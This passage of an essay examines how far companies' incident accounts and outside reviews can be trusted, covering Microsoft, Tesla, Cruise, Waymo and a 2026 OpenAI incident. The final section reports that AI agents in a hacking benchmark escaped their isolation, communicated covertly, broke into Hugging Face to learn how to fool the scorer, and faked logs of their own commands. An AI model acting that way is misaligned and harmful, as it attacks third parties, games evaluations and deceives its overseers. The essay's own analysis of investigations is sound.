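In the November interview, Microsoft said that it had realised the post was wrong soon after publishing it. Its engineers had worked out that a crash dump could have contained the key and could have left the secure environment, but they had never found such a dump. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft no longer thought the crash dump theory was more probable than its other theories. It had started with 46 theories, including theft by an employee and a quantum computer able to break the encryption.

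Early in the review, Microsoft told the board that the errors in the post were "not material". When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice, and that it would keep assessing whether to update the post when the investigation was complete. Microsoft published the correction eight days before the date on the board's report. The report was made public on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

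The board wrote that Microsoft corrected the post only after repeated questioning. Microsoft attributed the correction to its own "commitment to transparency and trust" and did not mention the board. A review board has an interest in showing that its questions achieve something, but the dates support its version. Microsoft had given the board the main fact in the correction four months earlier.

The error showed signs of bias because it favoured Microsoft and the company was slow to correct it after contrary evidence appeared. But the board did not find that Microsoft knew in September that the explanation was wrong, so the evidence of bias is much stronger for the delay than for the original mistake.

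The board learned of the error when Microsoft admitted it in an interview, not by searching Microsoft's computers. It also did not find the real cause. At a congressional hearing that June, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said that nobody yet knew how the hackers had got the key. The case supports the limited lesson that persistent outside questions can get a company to correct an account that its own process has left unchanged.

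### Why a false cause was worse than an unknown one

The Cyber Safety Review Board argued that losing a signing key by unknown means is far more serious than losing one by known means, because the company can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness that allowed the theft. When the board finished its review, it was still possible that the hackers had taken other keys or sensitive data the same way.

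Security staff at a bank that kept its email on Microsoft's servers could reasonably have concluded from the September post that the key had escaped by a known route that Microsoft had since blocked. If Microsoft had admitted that it didn't know the route, they would have had to plan for the route still being open. They might have paid for fuller logs, moved their most sensitive messages elsewhere or pressed Microsoft for answers.

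Microsoft also wrote in the post that it had resolved the race condition that, by its account, let the key into crash dumps. According to the correction, the race condition affected only whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key could be in it. Microsoft had therefore reassured customers that it had fixed a fault it had misdescribed.

Microsoft had some grounds for calling the errors immaterial. By early July 2023 it had disabled the stolen key, replaced other signing keys and fixed the flaw that let a consumer key get into business accounts. Its later investigation found no further victims, and in March it told customers they needed to do nothing more. The board did not identify any customer who made a worse decision because of the post. But customers differ in how much risk they can accept, and they couldn't judge this risk properly while they thought the cause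 was known.

The corrected text also kept a broader version of the original explanation. Microsoft said its "leading hypothesis" was still that operational errors had let the key out of the secure environment, and that someone had then reached it through an engineer's compromised account. This may well be right, since Storm-0558 did get into Microsoft's network through an engineer's account in 2021. That was the group's only other known intrusion there, although Microsoft had no direct evidence connecting the two. The correction was less fair to readers when it described the original post as saying that the theft "may have resulted" from a crash dump, which is milder than what Microsoft had written.

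Wanting to finish the investigation before publishing again does not explain this delay very well. Such caution is reasonable for a company in this position, since a second wrong answer would be worse than a late one. But the investigation was still unfinished in March, when Microsoft published a correction by saying what it had not found.

Two of the board's recommendations address this problem. It said cloud companies should be open at the start of an investigation about what they know and don't know, and should promptly correct significant errors in their public statements. AI developers could adopt both practices without waiting for a law.

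Microsoft did not dispute the board's report. *A Cascade of Security Failures* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), the record of the June 2024 hearing, quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepting responsibility for "each and every finding". Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credits the company with significant effort to improve its security. Joyce had sat on the board and so had no obvious reason to flatter Microsoft.

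### The board as a model for AI incidents

Eight of the twelve members who took part in the review represented federal bodies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency. The other four worked at Truist Bank, Verizon, the policy group Silverado and the Center for Internet Security, but served as individuals. By contrast, the US National Transportation Safety Board lets companies help gather facts but excludes them from the analysis.

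Microsoft did not choose the board's members or control the final text, so the review was much closer to an independent investigation than to a commissioned inquiry. But the government had a stake too, as a victim of the breach and a major customer of Microsoft. Several agencies with members on the board had also helped respond to the breach and given evidence about it. A report blaming Microsoft was more comfortable for those agencies than one blaming the response. The board did, however, recommend changes to the government's own security standards.

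Smith objected to a different conflict, the appointment of people who work for competitors of the company under review. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) reports that he called this "probably a mistake" and worried that such people would "make hay out of others' mistakes". Another member of the committee answered that any employees of perceived competitors had taken no part in the report. The list of participants is consistent with this, since it includes nobody from Amazon, Google or Oracle, Microsoft's rivals in cloud computing.

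Despite the recusals, all three rivals briefed the board, which cited their accounts of their own security when it concluded that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked. That comparison calls for a little more caution than the finding about the crash dump, which rests on Microsoft's own admissions.

The board's biggest weakness was probably that it depended on cooperation. It thanked participants for taking part voluntarily, and most of what it reported about Microsoft's internal investigation came from meetings with Microsoft. If the company had repeated the September explanation in November, the board could have asked to see the crash dump, but it might have struggled to learn much more.

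Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate. Thompson told the hearing that Microsoft supplied an estimated 85% of the federal government's productivity software, and warned that refusals to cooperate would speed up proposals to give the board greater powers. Thompson had also heard concerns that public hearings would discourage companies from helping the board in future. An AI developer would have less reason to cooperate if it had few government contracts, and lawsuits against it might also discourage it.

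Microsoft did not control the board, but the government that appointed it could still disband it, and the Trump administration did so in January 2025. *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the decision, reports that the board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US phone and broadband networks.

A replacement was still only a proposal in November 2026, when *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on one plan in Congress. A separate Democratic bill from September would let a new board compel witnesses to testify. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) points out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic largely control the investigation and public reporting of break-ins by their own AI models.

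## Crashes of automated cars at Tesla, Cruise and Waymo

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), unlike the Cyber Safety Review Board, can compel evidence. It investigates some road crashes as well as plane crashes, and it still invites the companies involved to help, under its party system. In 2018 Tesla lost its place in an NTSB investigation after publishing its own explanation of a fatal crash. Investigators could examine the car, the road and the driver's phone, so readers can check almost every line of Tesla's early account against their findings.

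### How the party system works

The NTSB chooses the parties to each investigation. The only exception in aviation, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*, is the Federal Aviation Administration, which joins by law. The board admits only organisations with useful technical expertise, and only their technical staff. Nobody in a legal or litigation role may take part.

Parties work in groups under an NTSB investigator, and each checks its group's factual report before the board publishes it. After that, they can only submit proposed findings. NTSB staff write the analysis, and the board's five members vote on the probable cause. A manufacturer can therefore argue its case, but it doesn't control the board's conclusions.

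Parties also agree not to release information from the investigation before the board does. The NTSB says, in a press release that Torque News reprinted, that incomplete releases encourage speculation about the cause. The ban also stops a company from using its inside access to publish only the facts that suit it. Under an older version of the rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a party needed the lead investigator's approval even to share information with its own employees outside the investigation. Airlines for America, a trade group, later asked for exceptions, according to the NTSB's 2014 proposal for new rules. The request was reasonable, since an airline that learns of a possible fault needs to check the rest of its fleet.

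The NTSB keeps the parties to an investigation out of its analysis, which limits their influence on the part of the report that is hardest to check. US law also bars lawyers from using the board's conclusions as evidence in a damages suit, although they can use its factual reports. NTSB analysts therefore have less reason than a company's staff to worry about how their wording will sound in court.

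The main criticism is that the board relies on the companies it is investigating. The NTSB (2024) acknowledges in its guidance that parties supply expertise it "may not possess". In 2000, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, warned that the most likely parties were also the most likely defendants in related lawsuits, and urged the board to rely more on outside experts such as university engineers. A company that knows its system best can influence which facts investigators look for, and excluding it from the later analysis does not prevent that.

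The usual reply is that no agency could employ experts on every aircraft and vehicle, and that the parties watch each other. A pilots' union, for example, has good reason to notice if a manufacturer blames the pilot too quickly. These checks work less well when only one company can read the data, as is often true of software.

### Tesla's account of the Mountain View crash

Walter Huang, 38, died after his Tesla Model X hit the end of a concrete divider on a highway in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. It steers within a lane and adjusts speed to the traffic, but the driver must keep watching the road.

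Tesla made three public statements in under three weeks. In the first, quoted by Digital Trends, it blamed the severity of the crash on the road's crash attenuator, a barrier meant to cushion an impact with the divider, because a previous collision had crushed it. In the second, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018), Tesla cited the car's logs and said that the driver had an unobstructed view of the divider for about five seconds and that "no action was taken". Tesla issued the third after Huang's family hired lawyers, and *Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash* (Korosec, 2018) printed it in full. In it, Tesla argued that the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so".

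The NTSB published a preliminary report in June 2018 and its findings in February 2020.

| | Tesla, March and April 2018 | NTSB, 2018 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What the car did | Autopilot was on | Autopilot steered out of the lane towards the divider, and the car sped up |
| Warnings | Several visual and one audible, "earlier in the drive" | Two visual and one audible in the final stretch on Autopilot, all more than 15 minutes before the crash |
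| Hands on the wheel | None detected in the last six seconds | The same, but detected for 34 of the last 60 seconds |
| The driver | Not paying attention | Distracted, probably by a phone game, and too reliant on Autopilot |
| Tesla's monitoring of drivers | Reminds drivers to hold the wheel | Ineffective, and made the driver's complacency easier |
| The barrier | Made the crash so severe | Huang would probably have survived if the state had repaired it |

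Tesla was right about the barrier and about Huang's inattention. The NTSB had better evidence of his inattention than Tesla did, because it obtained records from his phone. Almost every factual statement Tesla made about the drive was also accurate.

The worst omission is in the first row. Tesla had already retrieved the logs when it wrote its second statement, which described what the driver failed to do but left out the car's steering and acceleration. According to the preliminary report, Autopilot began steering left about seven seconds before impact, and the car accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph in the last three seconds. The NTSB's probable cause begins with Autopilot steering the car into the area between two diverging lanes.

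Tesla's statements about the warnings became more misleading over time. EEJournal quotes the preliminary report's finding that the alerts came more than 15 minutes before the crash. Tesla's second statement correctly placed them earlier in the drive. The third said only that they had happened several times "that day", so a reader could easily imagine Huang ignoring an alarm as the car approached the divider. No alarm sounded then, and according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, Tesla's collision-avoidance systems were not designed to detect the barrier and did not detect it.

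Tesla also said that Huang had told his family Autopilot was unreliable at that spot, and offered this as evidence that he knew the risk. But what he told them is equally good evidence that the system repeatedly made the same mistake there. The NTSB's later evidence confirmed that Huang had complained about it.

Tesla cited the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, for the claim that an early version of Autopilot had reduced crashes by 40%. NHTSA had calculated that figure from data Tesla supplied. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm, sued for the data and reported in 2019 that mileage was missing for most of the cars. Among the cars with complete records, crashes had become more frequent after Tesla installed Autopilot's steering feature. That group was too small and unusual to show that Autopilot was dangerous, but the 40% figure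 had no sound basis.

The family's lawyers, who also had a stake, told Korosec that Autopilot was defective and "likely caused Huang's death", without mentioning distraction. Each side identified part of the cause and left out the part that hurt its case. The NTSB's list of seven safety issues, reproduced in CollisionWeek (2020), included both parts, along with the highway's condition and weak federal oversight of such systems. Neither Tesla nor the family's lawyers had much to gain by investigating NHTSA.

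### Did Tesla withdraw, or did the NTSB remove it?

Tesla and the NTSB also gave conflicting accounts of how their cooperation ended. According to a timeline by Fortune (2018), Tesla said on 11 April 2018 that it had withdrawn from the party agreement because a ban on releasing information for more than a year was "unacceptable". The next day the NTSB announced that it had removed Tesla for breaking the agreement.

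The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, gave the board's version in a letter to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk (NTSB, 2018). He wrote that when they spoke on 6 April about an earlier release of crash data, Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party to the investigation. Tesla then issued its third statement without consulting the board. On 11 April, Sumwalt phoned again to say that the board had revoked Tesla's party status. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) likewise reported that Tesla "withdrew" to pre-empt its removal.

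Sumwalt had an interest in protecting the board's authority, but his letter is still better evidence than Tesla's account. It gives dates, names another official who was on the second call, and was sent to the person best placed to contradict it. Tesla responded by repeating that it had withdrawn and accusing the board of caring more about headlines than safety. Sumwalt also wrote that the NTSB expected to keep working with Tesla on two other investigations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Tesla could not accept the party rules on principle.

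Tesla's objection to the delay was reasonable, since the NTSB took 23 months to publish its findings and people driving the same cars had an interest in knowing sooner. But to be open, Tesla would have had to publish the logs, or at least describe the steering and acceleration, and it instead used its freedom to publish an argument about who was to blame.

The NTSB finished its work after losing Tesla's help, but it can only make recommendations, so its findings did not compel anyone to act. When it issued the findings, Sumwalt complained that Tesla had still not replied to recommendations from an earlier fatal crash, although five other carmakers had.

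### The missing data in the Benavides case

The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which reviews several such crashes, notes that no rule required carmakers to record how their automated systems were operating. The manufacturer therefore decides what to record and usually holds the only easily accessible copy. This caused serious problems in a lawsuit over another Tesla crash.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to find a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla blamed a distracted driver and said the crash had "nothing to do with" Autopilot.

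The dispute concerned a "snapshot", a package of camera and sensor data that a Tesla sends to the company after a crash. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the victims' side began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using the identifiers it normally gives such files, found nothing and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no more log data to hand over.

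That August, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly then opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes, the hacker found the data and a record that Tesla had received it moments after the crash. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

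Whether Tesla hid the data is a separate question. Electrek (2025), an electric-vehicle news site, called the company's conduct "a lengthy journey of deception and misdirection". Tesla's lawyer called it clumsy. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent and ordered it to pay the costs of recovering the data, but she was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. Tesla (2025) later overstated this ruling by citing it as a finding that there had been no cover-up. Bloom was deciding whether to impose one of the most severe penalties available, which required strong proof of bad faith, and she found the proof insufficient.

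The later evidence still gives some reason to suspect Tesla. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla software manager testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Tesla also had to retract testimony from a technician who said they had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Neither proves that Tesla meant to deceive anyone, but the error favoured Tesla, and the company corrected it only after outsiders had found the evidence themselves.

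Tesla argued that it had no motive to hide data that helped its case. The recovered video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer said the video showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs pointed out that the car had detected the obstacles, planned a path straight through them and given no warning that the road was ending. The video established what the car detected, but it is consistent with both accounts of who was responsible.

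In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company owed $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, listed the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the judgment.

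The verdict is weaker evidence about the crash than an NTSB report would be. Tesla argues that testimony about the data prejudiced the jury, and someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect. The recovered data is more valuable, but greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access and that the same method would not work on a crash today.

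### Cruise and the 20 feet it left out

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran her over and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

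Cruise told the press that another driver had caused the collision and that its own car had "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". Both statements were accurate. Its staff also showed reporters a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise learned about this within hours but did not correct its public account.

The next day, Cruise staff met several regulators and played them a longer video. They did not mention the dragging aloud, and Cruise left it out of its written crash report to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

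General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the car. Cruise published the results in January 2024. Exponent found that the car's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have realised something was wrong and remained stopped.

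Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and collected more than 200,000 documents. It found that over 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. They concluded the evidence did not establish that employees intended to mislead officials at those meetings.

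The finding about how many employees knew of the dragging deserves more trust than the conclusion about intent. An outsider without subpoena power could hardly have discovered the number, and it embarrassed Cruise, which paid for the report. The conclusion about intent mattered most to Cruise's legal position while federal prosecutors were investigating, and readers couldn't see the interviews behind it. A private law firm also can't compel officials to testify, so it was poorly placed to resolve a disagreement about what those officials saw on their screens.

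In November 2024, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission doesn't directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, which concerned the meetings rather than the written report. But someone who had read only the law firm's conclusion would have had too favourable a view of the company.

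Cruise also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete reports and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, which licenses robotaxi services. Its fines came to about $2.1 million in all, but losing its permits did the company far more harm. Cruise's chief executive resigned within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

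Cruise's omission came to light because a complete video existed and a regulator eventually got it. Only afterwards did the commissioned inquiry explain how the omission had happened.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has as much to gain from a good safety record as Tesla or Cruise. Its staff write most of the research on Waymo's safety, but they publish it in a form that lets outsiders redo much of the work.

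A Waymo team led by Kristofer Kusano published its largest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in 2025, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million driverless miles. The team found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo updates similar figures on its website every few months. By September 2025, those figures covered about 127 million miles and showed roughly 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes of any kind.

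The researchers first count Waymo's crashes at a given level of severity, whoever was at fault, and divide by the miles its cars drove. They then work out a crash rate for human drivers in the same areas from police crash records and official traffic estimates. Finally, they adjust the human rate for known differences, for example by giving more weight to the busier parts of each city, where Waymo does more of its driving.

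Another adjustment accounts for crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA has estimated that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury rate by nearly half. This is sensible, because Waymo must report even minor injuries, but it also makes Waymo's cars look safer by comparison. Without the adjustment, an 80% reduction in injury crashes would become about 71%. Crashes that set off an airbag need no such correction, and they also show a large reduction.

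| Ingredient | Where it comes from | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's crashes | Reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA | Yes, although Waymo writes the reports |
| Human crash rates | State crash records and official traffic estimates | Yes |
| Adjustments | Published methods | Yes, and readers can substitute their own |
| Miles driven | Waymo | Partly, from its filings in California |
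| Camera footage, sensor logs and near misses | Waymo | No, unless Waymo or an authority releases them |

Waymo reports its own crash counts, so it might be able to leave crashes out. The Cruise case shows that a company can file a misleading report, but also that it risks prosecution if it does. Serious crashes also tend to lead to police reports, injured people and lawyers, so Waymo would find it hard to hide enough of them to account for a 90% difference, though minor collisions could more easily go unreported.

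Mileage is more tempting to falsify, because doubling the reported miles would halve every crash rate. Missing mileage data also undermined the 40% claim about Autopilot. Waymo publishes its miles by area, and California's utilities regulator releases some trip data, so a large exaggeration in California would probably be noticed. Outsiders have less data to compare with in other states.

Insurance claims provide a further check, because people outside the company file them. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The study was not independent, because Waymo staff co-wrote it and the company supplied the claims against its own cars, but it reached a similar result using a different kind of evidence.

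Americans die in crashes a little more than once per 100 million miles of driving, so 127 million miles is too few to compare death rates reliably. Averages also reveal little about particular failures. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses about 20 times. Waymo recalled its software that December. Nobody had been hurt, so these incidents did not appear in the crash rates. The district knew about them because its buses had cameras.

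Waymo's claims are harder to check when they concern a single crash. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This may be right, but outsiders could not test it without the car's logs. The result also depends on the driver chosen for comparison. Waymo assumed a driver who approached at the same speed as its car, but a careful human might have slowed down sooner on seeing children outside a school.

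## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

Only Waymo holds the logs behind its account of the Santa Monica crash, but OpenAI let three outsiders read many of its logs after an incident in July 2026. The outsiders and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August. Hugging Face, the victim, had kept its own records and also published an account, so readers can compare what three parties wrote about the incident.

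OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI agents could hack. Agents are models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a target program through a specified weakness and bring back a piece of text, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Without being told to, many of them found one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

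### How the story changed

Hugging Face published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had got into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack but did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Both guesses were wrong, but Hugging Face had labelled them as guesses, which Microsoft did not do with its crash dump explanation.

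On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a test. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and said the models had been trying to steal the test's solutions. It did not say how many agents were involved or mention that they had communicated with each other. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentioned only one model, although the article quoted OpenAI on the combination of models.

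OpenAI then came under pressure to say more. At a media round table on 23 July, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions by saying the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July OpenAI corrected its description of the more capable model, which was an internal research prototype it had never planned to release.

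OpenAI staff made the next large disclosure on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. They revealed that agents had been using a shared internal system as a message board since May and had continued to attack OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Three weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, published 91 pages on the same day.

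| | OpenAI on 21 July | The two reports of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Not given | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 of whom joined the attack |
| Main model | A "pre-release model" | An internal prototype, which made up about 95% of the agents involved |
| Communication | Not mentioned | More than 70,000 messages and files in under a week |
| Motive | To steal the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
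| First signs of trouble | Not given | Messages between agents from 12 May, unauthorised internet access from 26 May |
| Discovery | By OpenAI's security team | After Hugging Face's notice, and after several missed warnings |

OpenAI's statement of 21 July was most misleading about the discovery. It said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to OpenAI's technical report, the company learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public notice and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July and concerned activity inside its own network. Staff connected this activity to the break-in the next day, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of the stolen credentials OpenAI had found. OpenAI had discovered something internally, but a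 reader of the statement could easily have believed that it caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. By the time OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* points out.

The correction about motive matters more for understanding the agents. According to the outside investigators, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it. This was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check.

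The first version was more favourable to OpenAI, because looking up answers is ordinary cheating, while breaking into another company to hide the cheating is more alarming. It was also the natural guess for someone who had just found the agents searching for test material. It is harder to explain why OpenAI published both versions of the motive on 26 August. The technical report describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post summarising that report, OpenAI writes that most agents already had the flag and that many kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer.

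### The terms of the outside inquiry

METR, a non-profit that had earlier reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss safety work, ran the inquiry with Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood; Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. They describe the conditions of their work more fully than most commissioned investigators do.

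| Condition | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices in three visits, after an original plan for two days |
| Dates covered | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and the contents of the main message board |
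| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers in some depth |
| Main model | No access (OpenAI said that its own researchers had none either) |
| Publication | The investigators could describe the general scope and terms, and OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

The free model use that OpenAI provided covered a cost of the investigation, and nobody at METR could have used it for anything else. But the investigators could not have analysed the evidence as quickly without it.

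On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them not intended for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to their behaviour?

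The first six questions resemble ones in a general framework that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is a fair question, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents cannot solve 30–40% of its tasks in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were those with impossible tasks. The question also encourages an answer that partly blames the test. The list omitted the framework's questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its plans for preventing another.

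OpenAI explained the dates by saying that an agent first gained administrator access to the internal system on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The end date has independent support, because Hugging Face says it shut the agents out that day, which matches the transcripts.

But stopping there left out 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. One of the models involved came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release. On 28 July, OpenAI had said publicly that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. That was accurate, and in August OpenAI disclosed the family connection, adding that the two models had gone through different later stages of training. METR and Redwood could not check any of this. The dates made sense for studying the attack on Hugging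 Face, but they also kept the investigators from examining the events most closely connected to OpenAI's next product.

### How the investigators found out what was missing

On the first visit, the investigators received about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more, all selected by OpenAI. They had no direct access to its systems, so they could not look for others. On the second visit, they tested the selection by drawing 100 random messages from the message board and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI found six with a more careful search. It then ran a larger version of the test and traced about a quarter of the attack messages, which suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

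OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, but its search terms missed some of the ways agents talked about the attack. There is no sign that it meant to mislead. Still, a report based on the original selection would have described a minority of the evidence. OpenAI had earlier gone ahead without the broader data that METR proposed, saying it would take substantial time to assemble. After seeing the test results, it invited the investigators back a third time and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search that they could understand. They repeated the test and traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and believed they had matched another six to an agent.

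The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully faked the records of some of their own commands. At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes, all of them apparently small experiments. If OpenAI had not extended access again, the published report would have lacked one of its most important findings, and nobody outside the company would have known.

The sampling test worked for much the same reason as the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The investigators could estimate how much evidence was missing without seeing it, but they needed a second set of records, the message board, that OpenAI had not filtered in the same way.

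### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI used its right to redact mostly to protect trade secrets. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some numbers and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Many of these cuts are marked in the public version where they occur.

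A company with this power could remove something important and any mention of the removal. The redaction summary statement is meant to expose that. On the report's first page, the investigators write that, except where they say otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on how to describe each cut. If they had failed to agree on an important one, the investigators would presumably have had to change or drop the statement, and an attentive reader would have noticed.

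This is better than what happened with METR's gpt-oss review, where readers learned of a cut only from a footnote. It gives OpenAI a reason to allow honest descriptions of its redactions, because a missing statement would look worse than most of the things it might want to hide. But the investigators decide what counts as important based on their own conclusions, which cover seven questions. A detail about how OpenAI trained the main model could matter a great deal to a regulator even if it had no bearing on how agents collaborated.

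OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the outside investigators made corrections and changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Seeing the drafts let OpenAI prepare for what the investigators would say about it. OpenAI drew on their work for its own report, but they did not see that report before publication and so could not respond to it in advance.

### METR's disclosure about its own judgement

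In a footnote, Greenblatt and colleagues say that METR's work depends on strong relationships with AI companies. While investigating, they were also conscious that they might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

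The investigators say that their stake had an effect, and they say where. Ordinary disclosures only state that a stake exists. The effect probably favoured companies, since a group that wants companies to invite it back will lean towards wording they can accept. Few of the disclosures in the medical studies gave readers this much information.

Outsiders can't tell which judgement calls the investigators mean. Even readers who discount generous wording can't recover a paragraph that the investigators decided not to fight for. Wording is also hard to separate from conclusions, because a report's emphasis affects what people take from it. The investigators write that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" and thank OpenAI several times for its openness. They may believe every word, and they had a good deal to be thankful for, but the pressure they describe would show in passages like this.

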